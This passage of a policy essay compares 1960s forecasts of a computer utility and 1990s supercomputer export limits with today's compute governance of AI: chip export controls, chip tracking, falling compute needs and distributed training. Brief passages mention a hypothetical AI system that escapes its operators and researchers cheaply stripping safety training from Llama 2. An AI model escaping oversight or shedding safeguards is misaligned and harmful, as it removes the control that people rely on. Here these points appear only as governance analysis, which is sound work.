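Selwyn also studied how companies behaved, using records of nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing. In industries where the average plant was twice as large, computers were only about 35 percent more powerful. He inferred that companies with modest needs were buying larger computers than they needed because large machines cost less per calculation. But he also noticed that the overwhelming majority of installed computers were fairly small. Managers wanted to control their own machine and keep their files secret, and some enjoyed the prestige. Programs written for one computer usually would not run on another. In 1969, anyone could have seen these reasons to doubt that computing would become a utility, without foreseeing any new inventions.

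In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, written about 25 years after he proposed the law, Grosch conceded that manufacturers had used it to set prices, which made it partly self-fulfilling and harder to test. He still defended it. His original data points had included logarithm tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and early electronic computers, so he saw no reason why a new design should break the pattern. He argued that a cheap minicomputer stopped being cheap once the buyer added the disks, printers and software needed for real work.

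Later tests contradicted him, though in different ways. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law seemed to hold within groups of machines of similar size and power but not between them. A larger mainframe could still be a better buy than a smaller one, but neither was necessarily a better buy than a collection of microcomputers. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the relationship between price and power differed from class to class and that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. It also mattered whether a machine was made by IBM or compatible with IBM's, which suggests that prices reflected competition as well as engineering. Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) went furthest, finding constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money bought twice the power. If so, the sixteen companies would have gained nothing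 by sharing a larger machine.

Shape of Code doubts that anyone can now settle whether Grosch's law held. Knight's overall result came close to the law, but individual years in his data did not, and some later studies contained statistical artifacts. Ein-Dor's result is still the most instructive for judging other forecasts, because someone who followed only mainframes could have kept confirming the law into the 1980s while customers were moving to machines it did not describe.

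### The fear of central data banks

Greenberger expected the utility to record more and more of daily life. Shoppers would pay with cards that drew on a central balance. Researchers would order studies from the utility's files instead of sending out interviewers. The utility could charge once for processing a sale and again for the data about it. He admitted that combining computer-run markets with central control of credit might sound "more than a bit Orwellian", but he thought it had enormous potential for good.

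Other writers were more worried. *Social Implications of the Computer Utility*, a RAND paper, predicted that cheap information and widely distributed computing power would threaten privacy in government and business. Selwyn mentions the possibility of a federal "National Data Bank" covering every person and organization. In the mid-1960s, economists and statisticians had proposed a National Data Center to let researchers combine records that federal agencies kept separately. Critics in Congress feared it would become a file on every citizen, and the government never built it.

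This fear could come true without a central utility. To compile a file on someone, an organization needs computer-readable records and a way to match them. It can do the matching on a rented share of a giant machine, on its own mainframe or on a desktop computer. Cheap computers let smaller organizations compile such files too. By 2011 governments and companies held vast stores of personal data, and Facebook had more than 500 million members.

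The remedies depended more on the forecast. Baran wanted professional licensing standards for computer utilities, partly to protect privacy. Such licenses would have had little effect on a lender or an employer that kept files on its own computer. The Privacy Act of 1974, by contrast, restricts what federal agencies may do with records about people, whatever kind of computer holds them.

Grosch's law was the main reason to expect a monopoly in computing power, and personal computers removed that reason. If the FCC had granted a computing utility an exclusive franchise in 1966, it might have protected that utility from the minicomputers that were about to undercut it. Selwyn thought the economies of scale were real but still advised gathering experience with large shared systems before regulating them. The FCC decided to keep data processing separate from regulated telephone service, and *The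 Network Utility* (Werbach, 2011) credits that decision with helping the computer industry flourish.

Yet one company, IBM, did dominate, mainly by selling and leasing machines rather than by running a utility. According to the antitrust suit that the Justice Department filed in January 1969, IBM made between 69 and 80 percent of computer sales in every year from 1961 to 1967. At the end of the century the government was in court against Microsoft, whose operating system ran on most personal computers. Software had been Greenberger's second reason to expect a monopoly, and it proved a more durable source of market power than large machines. He had pointed to the expense of writing it, but Microsoft benefited more from the number of programs that ran only on its operating system.

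### The return of central computing

Much of the centralization came back with cloud computing, in which people store files and run programs on a company's distant machines. Werbach writes that the forecasters of the 1960s were wrong, "or perhaps just forty years early". He sees the exception as the period from about 1980 to 2000, when most computers were personal machines with no remote connection. Fano had promised users a wide variety of services, storage for their private files and an easy way to work together, and Werbach considers the same features central to cloud platforms.

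Calling the forecast "forty years early" is generous, because Irwin was forecasting the next decade and GE was planning investments that had to pay off well before 2010. A regulator that acted on the forecast in 1966 would have spent most of those forty years with rules for an industry that did not exist. The cloud also did not replace the computers people owned. Greenberger had imagined simple terminals attached to a central machine, but cloud customers today usually connect with a laptop or phone that is itself a powerful computer.

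The cloud also became cheap for different reasons. Fast, inexpensive networks removed the line charges that had ruined time-sharing. Cloud data centers use many mass-produced processors instead of one giant computer. Shape of Code attributes the savings of such systems to bulk discounts and to spreading fixed costs over many machines. The forecasters were therefore partly right about centralization, even though Grosch's law was no longer a reason for it.

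This complicates the lesson that computing spreads out over time. In 1985 an observer could reasonably have dismissed the central utility as a product of 1960s technology. But that observer would have been extrapolating from the personal computer, just as Greenberger had extrapolated from the mainframe. The same caution applies to anyone who assumes that today's concentration of AI chips must last or must disappear.

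### Predicting functions and predicting machines

Greenberger began his article by assessing an earlier forecast. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush had predicted that future calculating machines would be electrical, versatile, easy to adapt, controlled by instructions, extremely fast and able to record results for reuse. Greenberger wrote that "in a functional sense" these predictions had "scored a virtual bull's-eye", although Bush did not foresee programs stored in a computer's memory and was not counting on transistors.

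The distinction also applies to other parts of Bush's article. He described the memex, a desk that would hold a person's books and letters on microfilm and let the owner link one item to another. Computers made the microfilm obsolete, but people now follow links between documents all day. Bush also imagined the memex as a private machine, which was closer to the personal computer than what Greenberger predicted 19 years later.

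Greenberger's own forecasts divide in much the same way. He correctly expected shops to check a customer's credit instantly, people to order from catalogs at home, and computers to run stock exchanges and help prepare tax returns. He was less accurate about who would own the computers and how the industry would be organized, the questions that mattered most to the FCC.

Functional forecasts can fail too. Greenberger thought central oversight of credit and markets could bring the United States "within an arm's length" of stabilizing its economy. Computers did take over much of the trading and record-keeping he expected them to, but he overestimated their effect on the economy, which continued to have recessions and financial crises.

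Functional forecasts also succeed partly because they are vague. Bush predicted machines at least 100 times as fast as those of 1945, but he set no date and no upper limit, so he would have been right whether that speed took five years or fifty. A prediction that AI will help attackers find flaws in software can likewise remain true after LLMs are replaced, and it is a good reason to start fixing software now. It is less useful to a government deciding whom to license or which buildings to inspect. Those decisions require a forecast about the machines themselves, including how many an attacker would need and who could afford them.

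## Whether dangerous AI will keep needing large numbers of advanced chips

Many proposals for controlling AI assume that a dangerous system will need thousands of advanced chips and that few organizations can get them. If so, governments can monitor or limit AI by monitoring or limiting the chips. Specialists call this compute governance, after "compute", the processing power used to train or run an AI system. Grosch's law once made large computers look like the only economical kind, and compute governance likewise depends on large installations being able to do what small ones cannot.

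Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) were the first to state the argument in full, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so both are very hard to control. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and while one person is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

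### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Each holds because of how companies build AI today.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they need so much power and space. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such clusters sit in buildings the size of several football fields, which need permits and large power connections. Looking for these clusters would reveal dangerous AI development only if developers train dangerous systems at large scale and mostly in one place. Even then, satellite images show the building but not what its computers are doing, so inspectors would need reports from the operator.

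Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a government can block its sale. Excludability helps only if dangerous AI needs chips that people do not already own.

Officials can quantify compute by multiplying the number of chips by their arithmetic speed, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. But arithmetic speed is a good measure only while arithmetic limits training. A cluster's memory or the links between its chips can also limit training.

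Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers. It relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knew how to build. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data center GPUs. This concentration gives governments leverage only if AI needs the most advanced chips.

Sastry and colleagues studied deep learning, which uses far more compute than some other AI techniques, and they write in a footnote that this choice "admittedly biases our analysis toward the conclusion that compute is important". They defend the choice on the grounds that deep learning dominates the field. They say compute governance works best when a given ability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using that much requires a large data center. They concede that long-run trends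 are slowly weakening all three conditions.

### Export controls, chip tracking and proposed caps

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The original rule covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but had slower links. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 too in October 2023. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

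The US approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters (*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). By number alone, 900,000 chips would fill 45 clusters the size of Amazon's. But the approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

Congress was by then close to tightening the rules. Beijing had already objected in July, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported, when lawmakers moved to put three export measures into the annual defense bill. Support grew in November after a spy scandal, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the measures, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress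 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of December 4 none of the three was law:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in other countries, and it would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
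- The Chip Security Act would make companies keep track of advanced AI chips after export, by location or through inventory checks, under rules from the Commerce Department.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

One way to track a chip is to time its reply to a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Nvidia has announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to run its own tracking software. Its co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

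Proposals for international agreements go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes enabling governments to halt large training runs worldwide by combining a global chip registry and production quotas with controls inside the chips. A chip could count its own calculations and stop at a limit, or it could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its license. Another control would let a chip communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, so that nobody could join small clusters into a large one. Sastry and colleagues describe similar controls as highly speculative and unproven.

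### How fast the need for chips is falling

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about 250 of the same chips in four years and a single chip in nine. During an 18-month ban on chip sales, the compute needed would fall by about four fifths at the same rate.

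The four-year figure is an 81-fold drop, within the 10- to 100-fold range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered possible by 2030. The nine-year figure is much less certain, because nobody knows how long the trend can last. The estimate is also based on language models, so a different paradigm could start from a much higher or lower requirement.

The trend depends on researchers continuing to find improvements, which also takes chips. To see how many, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated how much computing went into the original research paper for each. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit on total calculations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The team that invented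 the transformer ran its experiments on one machine with eight older GPUs.

Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research. But the study counts innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the improvement. It also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI. These omissions make the research appear to have used less computing power than it did. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably design smaller experiments and give up on weak ideas sooner.

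The research itself is also using more computation, about 2.5 times as much each year among innovations that used a significant amount. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could then slow progress, even though companies used 10 to 100 times that much computation to train leading models in 2025.

### Improvements that work only at large scale

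An improvement that a small team can discover may still be of little use to a small team. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, therefore separate two kinds of advance. Compute-independent advances help by a similar amount at any scale, while compute-dependent advances help little, or even do harm, until a developer has a lot of compute. They measure both with the compute-equivalent gain:

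gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same performance

A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute, and a gain below 1 means it makes training less efficient.

Sanderson and colleagues tested five techniques on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They trained an unmodified model for 50,000 steps and noted its final error, then recorded how many steps modified models took to match that error. If a modified model never matched it, they compared the two models at the lowest error the modified model reached.

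| Technique | Expected type | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart words are | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, which moves data around the chip more efficiently | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
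| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored data | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips many comparisons between words | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

With the first three techniques combined, the smaller model matched its target after about 14,400 steps instead of 50,000. FlashAttention barely changed the number of steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. So a team with few chips can make real progress.

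The results are weaker evidence for the distinction between dependent and independent gains. The supposedly independent gains shrank when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The supposedly dependent techniques improved, but only to about the level of the unmodified model, so the experiment never showed a benefit from them. The reported gain of 0.96 for the larger model with sparse attention is also hard to explain, because that model finished with a lower error than the unmodified one, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. Two small models also cannot establish a trend that extends to systems many thousands of times larger.

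The evidence for compute-dependent advances comes more from the history of larger models. Using published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each word. No compute-independent advance they examined had an estimated gain above 2. Earlier research also found that an older kind of network was more efficient than the transformer at small scale.

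The transformer fits both arguments. A small team discovered it with eight GPUs, but the organizations that gained the most from it had thousands. A limit on chips would not have prevented the discovery, though it could have affected who could exploit it.

### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known example cited to argue that export controls do not work. DeepSeek reported training it in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well or worse, but took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about eleven times as many, on the better H100. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out its earlier research and experiments.

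Even if the figures are right, they do not show that a leading model can be trained without advanced chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which few terrorist groups or hobbyists could have assembled, so the training took almost two months. The H800 was also legal to sell to China until October 2023, so the model is a poor test of the stricter rules that followed. DeepSeek's chief executive still thought that chips mattered. Sanderson and colleagues quote him as saying that the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

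DeepSeek is better evidence against a narrower claim, that limiting a country's access to chips will keep it far behind. Its engineers worked around slower links between chips and came close to the best American models of the time. Export controls might still have limited how many such models the company could train, how many experiments it could run, and how many customers it could serve.

### Training across distant sites and on other hardware

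In ordinary training, each chip works on its own share of the data, and the chips combine their results after every step. That requires very fast links, which is one reason companies put the chips in one building. For example, a model with 10 billion weights is about 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If chips at different sites exchange results over that connection after every 10-second step, they spend 94 percent of their time waiting.

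A method called DiLoCo reduces the problem by letting each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In the same example, if the sites combine changes every 500 steps, waiting takes up about 3 percent of the time. Barnett mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several sites in this way, and warns that such progress could significantly challenge rules that target large training runs. However, INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of its time.

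Distributed training makes searching for giant data centers less effective, since 20 small sites attract less attention than one large one. It could also defeat controls on the links between chips, because it works over slow connections. But the developer still needs to obtain about as many chips, so limits on chip sales would remain mostly effective. A rule that defines a cluster as chips in one building would not cover chips spread across several sites. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined the clusters it covered this way.

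Some leading models are already trained on Google's TPUs instead of GPUs, but TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips, so replacing one with the other would leave the supply chain about as concentrated. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues doubted that more exotic hardware would change much soon. They considered quantum computers distant and poorly suited to training, and optical computers mostly speculative. They thought neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain, were useful mainly for running models and would probably still come from the same factories.

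Ordinary consumer hardware could be more disruptive. Sastry and colleagues say that training a model on many linked gaming GPUs is possible in principle, although it would be less efficient and was not feasible over widely scattered machines when they wrote. Byrnes forecasts human-level AI trained on a single gaming GPU, which would make linking them unnecessary.

### Why chips could still matter

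The main counterargument is that greater efficiency also helps the organizations with the most chips. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while the largest training runs quadruple in size, roughly the growth rate for notable AI systems between 2010 and 2023. A group with a thousandth of the computing power that the leaders have today, and no way to get more, could match today's best model in a little over six years. By then the leaders would be using about 6,000 times as much compute as they do now, with the same improved algorithms, so the group would be further behind them than it is today.

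How reassuring this is depends on the threat. A country that wants military superiority needs better AI than its rivals, so chips would still matter a great deal. A terrorist group that wants help designing a pathogen needs only a system that is good enough, even if others have better ones. Those better systems could help defenders, and Sastry and colleagues suggest using the compute that governments can control to protect against threats from compute outside their control. But defenders would have to be ready before the ability to design pathogens spread, and it might spread early, since specialized systems can need much less compute than general ones. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins better than people could, with about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

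Running AI on a large scale also takes many chips, even if it was cheap to train. Amazon estimated that running models, rather than training them, made up 90 percent of its machine learning work, and Nvidia estimated 80 to 90 percent. In 2024 a single copy of a leading model needed perhaps a few dozen chips. At two dozen each, 10,000 copies would take 240,000 chips, though each copy can handle many requests at once. An attempt to automate much of an economy would therefore be hard to hide, and few places would have enough hardware to run many copies of a system that had escaped its operators.

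The need for many advanced chips is a weaker protection when one copy of a model is enough to do harm. A criminal who steals a model, or downloads one whose weights are public, avoids the cost of training. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat using one GPU and $200, and the model then answered most harmful requests. Smaller models also run on laptops and phones.

The reply assumes that scaling will keep improving AI. Sastry and colleagues state explicitly that the leaders stay ahead only while it does. If a new kind of AI gained little from extra chips, the organizations with the most chips would lose much of their advantage. They could still run more copies than anyone else, unless the new systems were also very cheap to run.

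### Which controls would survive

A new chip and a new algorithm would affect the controls differently. In the table, "new chip" means different hardware that does the same work, and "new algorithm" means one that can produce a dangerous system with a few ordinary chips.

| Control | After a change of chip | After a change of algorithm | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Works once officials update the list | Limits mass use, but not the training of one dangerous system | Limits mass use at most, and only with an updated list |
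| Limits on chipmaking machines | Works if the new chip needs the same machines | Works slowly, by limiting how many chips a country can make for mass use | Fails if other factories can make the chip |
| Tracking and limits inside chips | Works only if the new manufacturer builds them in | Misses older and consumer chips | Mostly fails |
| Watching large data centers | Works, because large sites still need power and cooling | Finds mass use, but not small training runs | Finds mass use only if it still takes large sites |

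A change of chip is therefore the easier problem. Officials can revise the list of controlled chips, as they did for the H800, although export officials in the 1990s struggled to update their limits on supercomputers fast enough. Controls on power use and on chipmaking machines depend least on a particular chip.

Rules are harder to adapt to a change of algorithm. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the limits as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under control. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data center AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so governments can regulate them while leaving almost everyone else alone. If a gaming computer could train a dangerous system, an effective limit would have to cover machines in millions of homes. Governments would have to accept that intrusion or rely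 on measures that don't involve chips, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software before attackers find its flaws.

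## How limits on supercomputer exports were overtaken in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful computers from China and other rivals by limiting the performance of the computers that companies could sell them. In the 1990s the rules covered supercomputers, which governments used to break codes, simulate nuclear explosions and design weapons. Between 1993 and 2002 officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold, and Congress's auditors concluded that the system did not work.

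### What the government controlled

The controls grew out of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Supercomputers were easy to control at first because they were large, manufacturers built very few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help long after the sale (Johnston, 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). When Japan began making supercomputers too, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of about ten named models.

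In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of named supercomputers with a performance limit. They counted any computer with an estimated peak speed of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a supercomputer. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan objected and the two countries settled on 1,500.

CoCom disbanded in 1994, and in January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, without a license. Tier 2 had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limit depended on who was buying. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially none. The table gives the tier 3 limits recorded in *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's auditor, the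 General Accounting Office (GAO), and in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), by the Congressional Research Service analysts McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 190,000 |

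In February 2006 the President set a new limit in a different unit, weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

A company needed a license to sell a machine above these limits to a tier 3 country, and the government usually granted one.

### How Stanford researchers chose a limit

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that export controls make sense only if three premises hold: some problems of great importance to national security require supercomputers, countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and something about the machines makes it possible to control them.

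Goodman and colleagues used the premises to calculate a limit. They estimated that in mid-1995 the most powerful computer already too widespread to control ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Then they looked for the least demanding military uses above that level. One group of uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another, which included defense against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A sensible limit had to lie between the uncontrollable level and the level the military uses required. But they expected the uncontrollable level to reach 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the starting point of both groups. They advised the government to redo the calculation at least once a year.

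Their method assumed that a single number for a single machine measured performance well enough. They wrote that they had "only minimally considered" most ways of linking separate computers, and they recommended a study of networks. In Dewar's terms, they had found a load-bearing assumption and warned that it was vulnerable. Five years later, according to GAO, the Commerce Department still had not assessed what linked computers meant for its licensing system.

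In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO objected that the study by Goodman and colleagues had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The researchers had said that controlling them would cost too much, but had not calculated the cost. They had suggested that a model becomes hard to track once manufacturers have sold between 200 and several thousand units. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

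GAO also criticized the study for never assessing what countries of concern could do with supercomputers, although the government had asked for this. Goodman replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials went ahead without the assessment, and they could not explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level that the study called uncontrollable.

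A second Stanford study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past." High-performance computers had many military uses, but it was getting harder to find one that satisfied all three premises.

### Ordinary computers caught up with the number

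In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip that fall and eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 early the next year. Officials therefore set the new limit at 28,000, just above the machines they expected to be on general sale. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a license for China under the 1996 civilian limit.

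Weapons did not become harder to design as the limits rose. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The second Stanford study identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Each time officials raised the limit to keep up with the market, they also allowed exports of computers that could run more of these applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that, according to Defense officials, the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and their view of what they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

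The usual account of slow regulators falling behind fast technology fits the early 1990s better than 2002. To justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the administration named ten companies that it expected to be selling machines that powerful by early 2002. GAO contacted them and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Officials had accepted the industry's forecast without checking it. Demand was also low. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

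### Linked computers defeated the unit

More frequent updates could have kept the number current, but they could not have solved the problem of clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share the work on one task. The limit applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could order twenty computers rated at 3,500 MTOPS each, or 70,000 in total, without any of them coming near the 28,000 limit.

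In May 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people were already building clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure the following February. The auditors' report in 2000 included a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Raising the limit to 70,000 would only have matched existing clusters, and buyers could have linked more machines to exceed it.

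Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS had become an "outdated and invalid" basis for licensing even single machines. The rating depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and did not measure how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or how well it communicated with other processors. Specialists who met in 1997 had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

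But a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was not as useful as a single machine with the same rating. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not provide capabilities comparable to a single machine's, while the State Department maintained that clusters had made it impossible to control exports effectively.

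A cluster handles a problem well if the problem divides into pieces that can run separately. If the pieces constantly need each other's results, the processors spend much of their time waiting, as AI chips do when a training run is spread over distant sites. Clusters therefore made the export limit nearly meaningless for some military work, but it still had some effect on the rest.

The government took years to replace its unit of computer speed. A panel of government and industry experts agreed on a new formula in 2004, according to GAO. The formula counts how many trillions of additions and multiplications on long numbers a computer can do per second. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary forum that succeeded CoCom, approved it in December 2005. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that moving to teraflops merely substituted one measure of speed for another. Officials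 could use a better formula to compare two computers more fairly, but not to learn how many of them a buyer planned to connect.

### What the old controls achieved

The Cold War controls have a better record than those of the 1990s, though sources disagree on how much better. Goodman and colleagues considered them effective "beyond reasonable expectations" and knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, also think CoCom broadly worked, but they list smuggled mainframes and supercomputers, including some that helped Soviet missile design.

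Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, so he was not a neutral judge. The Soviet economy also wasted much of what it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. A more skeptical Hoover Institution summary reports that even studies designed to measure how export controls affected Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of an effect.

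In the 1990s the controls could still make some weapons programs slower and more expensive. In 1998 the Energy Department concluded that supercomputers would help China's nuclear program most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions, because China had the expertise to use simulations and had more to learn from them than Russia did. A country building its first, simple nuclear weapon could manage with personal computers. GAO pointed out in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build.

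Many of the failures were unrelated to clusters or MTOPS. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 illegally obtained 17 American computers by GAO's count, or 16 by McLoughlin and Fergusson's, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. In China, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections by January 2002. Even a completed inspection could confirm only a computer's location, not how its owner used it.

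Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom that would apply to any hardware. Lists of forbidden goods tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce. Goods get out through smuggling and third countries. Allies quarrel over who bears the cost, as they did after the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse with China, which trades far more with American allies than the Soviet Union did and is much better at using foreign technology.

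### Whether AI chip controls repeat the mistake

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks the United States is repeating the mistake it made with supercomputer export limits. He recalls in *H200* that buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining less powerful chips, that faster chips kept making the limits obsolete, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects limits on AI chips to strengthen China's AI and chip industries too.

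Regulators have done the most to address the first problem. Since 2023 the American rules have considered a chip's performance density, meaning its processing performance divided by its area. Cutting a chip design in half halves its performance but leaves its density the same, so splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones is no longer an easy way around the limit. The rules also restrict the use of less powerful chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, a control close to the one the MTOPS system lacked. But officials can enforce this restriction only if they know where the chips end up. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese company Tencent very likely broke the rule by installing Nvidia's H20 chips in a facility used to train a large model.

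Lewis's second point is harder to answer. In the 1990s, the computing power needed to design a particular weapon stayed roughly constant while computers improved. With AI, chips are improving and the computation needed for a given ability is also falling. A fixed limit on chips, or on the total computation used in training, as in some AI laws, could therefore go out of date even faster than the MTOPS limits did.

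Lewis's third point is plausible, but his evidence for it is thin. He says China now ranks third in chip production, but it had commercial and military reasons to build chips anyway, and he does not estimate how much the controls added. The controls could still be worthwhile if they delayed China during the years that mattered most.

The supply of the relevant hardware has changed more than the rules have. In 2000, people could build clusters from personal computers sold in stores all over the world. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer companies, so governments have fewer to watch.

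The scale is different too. Twenty personal computers fit in one room, but replacing 20,000 advanced AI chips with chips a tenth as powerful would require 200,000 of the weaker chips, plus the power, buildings and fast connections to make them work together. That is a project for a government or a very large company.

But if a new training method needed only a few dozen ordinary processors, the experience of the 1990s would be much more relevant.

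## Whether the computation used in training will keep indicating danger

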